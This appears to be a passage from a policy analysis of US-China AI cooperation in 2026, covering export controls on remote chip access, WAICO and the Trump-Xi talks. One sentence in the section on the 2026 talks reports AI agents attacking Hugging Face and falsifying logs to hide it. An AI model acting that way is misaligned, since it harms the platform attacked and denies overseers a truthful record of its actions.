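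The formula works less well for China. With the same numbers and the same k, joining is worth 5 − (2 − 5) = 8 to Beijing, so it should be eager to join. Its reluctance must come from drawbacks that the example leaves out, such as dependence on American equipment. Each unit that these drawbacks subtract from China's own gain counts twice when k is 1, because it also reduces China's gain relative to the United States. Drawbacks totalling more than 4 would be enough to keep China out.

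### Washington wants to keep its lead

President Trump made the relative-gains argument after meeting Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more and said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

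In November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he added that its "bad elements" needed careful management (The Daily Jagran, 2026). The next day he announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

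Trump objects to rules from international bodies but will consider an understanding between two leaders. He would probably treat an organisation like CERN as another international body.

Trump also said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, and announced penalties for those that tried. If this becomes policy, the companies best able to build a joint facility on neutral ground might not be allowed to.

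Bessent told a congressional committee that Chinese developers "distill" American models, meaning that they train their own models on the answers, and called the term "a polite scientific word for steal". He also said that denying other countries advanced chips was very important, according to Yeni Safak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. Cui Fan, a Chinese economist, thinks Washington wants the two countries to manage risks together while it keeps its technological advantage (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)), which is a fair summary of what American officials say themselves.

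### The November rule on remote access

According to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026), the United States put the Chinese technology company Huawei on a restricted list in 2019 and limited China's purchases of advanced AI chips in 2022. Chinese firms could still rent time on such chips in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became major importers of these chips, partly because data centres there served Chinese customers.

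On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule to stop this. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the bureau claims that renting out chips in this way had been illegal since 2023, which may surprise many of the companies involved. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Its stated purpose is to keep certain foreign actors from "leveraging advanced computing power based on U.S. technology" to threaten American security and foreign policy (quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

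National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains the central provision, Section 744.24 of the export regulations. Suppliers need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre that will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or any country under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, and linked data centres count together. An operator that later wants to serve such customers also needs permission for chips it already has.

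The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch report cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is about 16,000 units per chip, which gives these totals for the two machines described earlier:

500 chips × 16,000 = 8 million

10,000 chips × 16,000 = 160 million

If Chinese researchers could use all of either machine, the small test bed for verification methods would stay under the limit, but the larger machine would be about 13 times the limit. The larger machine's operator might avoid needing a licence by never giving Chinese users more than 750 chips, or 7.5 per cent of the total. BIS can still require a licence below the limit if it decides that particular equipment poses an unacceptable risk.

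Paired test beds, one in each country, could exceed the limit if a network let them share work, because they would have 1,000 chips between them. Whether or not they were linked, the chips in China would need an export licence. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers can obtain under licence, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

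It is less clear which Chinese users the rule covers. National Law Review describes the customers as companies, while Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) refers to "entities", including those located in China. A Chinese university or state laboratory might count as an entity but not as a company. A joint facility would need to know before it opened whether the rule covers such institutions, since they would probably be its main Chinese users.

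The rule also covers models. According to Jones Day, anyone who uses remote access to train or supply a model for a restricted customer needs a licence. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also describes the rule as applying beyond the direct customer. If American staff trained a large model at the joint facility and gave Chinese members a copy, the facility might need a licence even if no Chinese researcher had used the chips.

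Export controls also complicate the choice of host country. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes the remote-access control as applying to operators outside the United States. A machine on American soil might therefore fall outside the rule, but China would trust that site least. A neutral site abroad would suit both sides better, but the rule would apply there.

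BIS will judge applications case by case, so a government that wanted a joint facility could still license one. The rule also formally repeals a Biden-era control on exporting model weights that officials had never enforced. Lending a model to a joint facility may now be legally simpler than lending the chips to run it, though the model's owner would still have to agree.

The American position could also change. BIS stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, favours selling American chips to China, while Bessent is more hawkish. WilmerHale also notes that BIS used to advise that its regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service, and had supported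 a bill to let it regulate such services. Companies can comment on the rule until January 2027.

### Beijing does not want to depend on it

China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the rule, according to the state newspaper Global Times (2026). Beijing warned on 17 November that it would take countermeasures. It had a practical reason to object, because Chinese firms could lose computing power they already rented. Data centres that serve them above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. A joint facility built with American chips could lose its Chinese users in the same way.

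China has been reducing its dependence on American chips for some time. In August 2025, Beijing was reportedly urging companies to avoid the H20, an Nvidia chip that Washington had just allowed them to buy again. Bessent said this showed that China was worried about Nvidia's chips becoming the standard there (Bloomberg's *Nvidia, AMD China revenue deal could be model for others, says Bessent* (2025)). In November 2026, he said Chinese customers had ordered few H200s because China was building its own chips, though he thought China was probably many years behind.

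Bessent has an interest in presenting weak sales as China's choice, but Chinese commentators also expect American restrictions to make China more self-sufficient, according to Asia Times (2026). At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Huawei showed a system that links many of its own chips to train large models. A government that pays to build a domestic industry would have little reason to return its researchers to Nvidia hardware.

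Chinese officials also distrust American hardware. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20 chip. It cited calls by American lawmakers for exported chips to carry tracking functions. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. China would presumably object even more to the licence-controlled chips proposed for verification, which stop working without outside approval.

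China's position in nuclear talks may be the best guide. The Global Times article on Trump's visit argues that three-way nuclear negotiations would be unfair and unrealistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller than the American and Russian ones. China could make the same argument about AI, since an agreement that counted and capped computing power would preserve the American lead. The Soviet Union raised a similar objection to the Baruch Plan.

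Beijing publicly presents AI safety and development as goals to pursue together. After the May summit, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that both countries should promote AI's development and improve its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi told the Shanghai conference in July that AI should remain under human control. InfoCom reports that in the same speech he opposed stretching the idea of national security and putting one country's security above that of others. He has also warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices". Beijing would therefore probably resist a facility that required slower AI development.

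### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has said it wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, and it has also founded its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China first proposed WAICO in July 2025. Dawn reported that in November Xi told APEC leaders the organisation could set rules and make AI a "public good for the international community".

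Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signatories include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil and Ethiopia, but not the United States. WAICO is to be an independent intergovernmental organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai.

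WAICO's relationship to the UN is ambiguous. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), citing the Chinese business magazine Caixin, places it outside the UN system. But Gokce's *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026).

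By early December 2026 there was no public sign that enough members had ratified the agreement to bring it into force, or that the organisation had started work. Its published aims are to promote cooperation and keep AI safe, fair and beneficial, with no mention of a shared computer. At the Shanghai conference, Xi separately promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years.

Xi came closer to proposing shared computing at a 2026 summit of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. He suggested a common cloud platform and a community for open-source AI, according to The Daily Jagran. Like the Western plans for a "CERN for AI", his plan would pool resources among partners and exclude the main rival.

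### Companies, spies and elections

Even if both governments wanted a joint facility, they would need the cooperation of the companies that own most of the relevant machines and models. A channel for sharing reports of AI incidents would face a smaller version of the same problem. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a system requiring its large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share.

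Fear of spying affects cooperation whether or not a particular suspicion is true. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive resigned in November 2026 over an affair with a businesswoman whom American officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry called the accusation a smear, and Nvidia's board saw no reason to think secrets had leaked. After the resignation, Trump's officials moved to close gaps in the chip controls. A joint facility would bring hundreds of Chinese and American specialists into regular contact, so similar suspicions would be almost inevitable.

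Domestic politics could end a commitment that both leaders meant to keep. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. According to Brookings, the delegations were poorly matched because the Americans sent technical experts while China's team included political and foreign-policy officials. That channel did not continue under the next American president. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an Asia Society paper on the new talks, warns that without agencies able to test models and follow up on decisions, support from leaders produces "a channel rather than a process".

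The present arrangement is weak because it depends on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Many Chinese foreign-policy specialists expect American hostility to return when Trump leaves office, if not sooner, according to Minval Politika's Russian-language summary of a *Foreign Affairs* article. A joint facility would take years to build and would have to outlast his presidency. Congress could also block the funding, as it has done for space cooperation with the Wolf Amendment.

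### The 2026 talks

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. In Washington that September, the two governments formally established the dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which closely match on these two points, though each side used its own name for the technology. The governments planned their next exchange for November.

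Recent accidents had shown why a channel might be useful. VOA cites one in which nearly 700 OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. If a similar accident happened across the Pacific, the victim might mistake it for a deliberate attack.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), records that Xi called for guarding against AI safety risks and keeping AI under human control. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the incident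 channel was still only agreed in principle and that its scope was unclear.

After the meeting, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. Rediff (2026) sets his account beside Xinhua's, which mentions human control but not the military. The two accounts are compatible, but China has not publicly confirmed the military part. TechRadar reports that neither government has explained how this understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

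| Meeting | Confirmed by both governments | Announced by one side or still undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A government dialogue on AI | Date and agenda |
| Washington, September | The dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | What counts as an incident and who reports it |
| Shenzhen, November | An action plan for overall relations | Exchange of testing methods, human control over major military actions, "joint guardrails" |
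| Miami, expected in December | Nothing yet | Agenda on AI |

None of the commitments from Trump and Xi's first three meetings of 2026 involves shared chips, a shared data centre or access to each other's unpublished models. Their fourth meeting was due at the G20 summit in Miami and was still several days away on 3 December, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

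### A foundation or a ceiling?

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation hard. Melanie Sisson of Brookings is more hopeful. She did not expect a breakthrough in November but told VOA that even a modest agreement could provide a foundation for future cooperation.

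The relative-gains formula fits McGuire's view fairly well. A warning about a runaway AI agent helps both countries about equally, as does a promise to keep humans in charge of military decisions. The gap in gains is therefore close to zero, and such deals are attractive even if k, the weight a government puts on that gap, is large. A shared computer would create a much larger gap, and nothing in the talks so far has reduced it.

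Experience in other fields gives Sisson's view some support. Godek and Elmgren argue in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* that the two countries can sustain talks when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some value in talking. Their example is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which officers discuss how to avoid dangerous encounters at sea and in the air. A working group under that agreement met in Shanghai the same week as the November summit.

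But the maritime agreement dates from 1998, and officers from the two militaries are still discussing how to avoid accidents. The agreement is good evidence that a narrow dialogue can last, but it gives little reason to expect that such a dialogue will grow into joint work. The two militaries also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication. The Korea Times reports that progress has been slow because American officials disagree among themselves.

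Some Chinese scholars would not expect or want the talks to grow quickly. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, one scholar calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic. She recommends technical exchanges on safety testing, as well as exercises in which the two countries work through an AI emergency together or in parallel.

On present evidence, McGuire is probably right about the near future. Exchanging testing methods is the step most likely to prove him wrong, because only that step could lead naturally to shared experiments. The two countries could start with a downloadable model, as the safety institutes did with Llama, and would need far fewer chips than the limit in the November rule.
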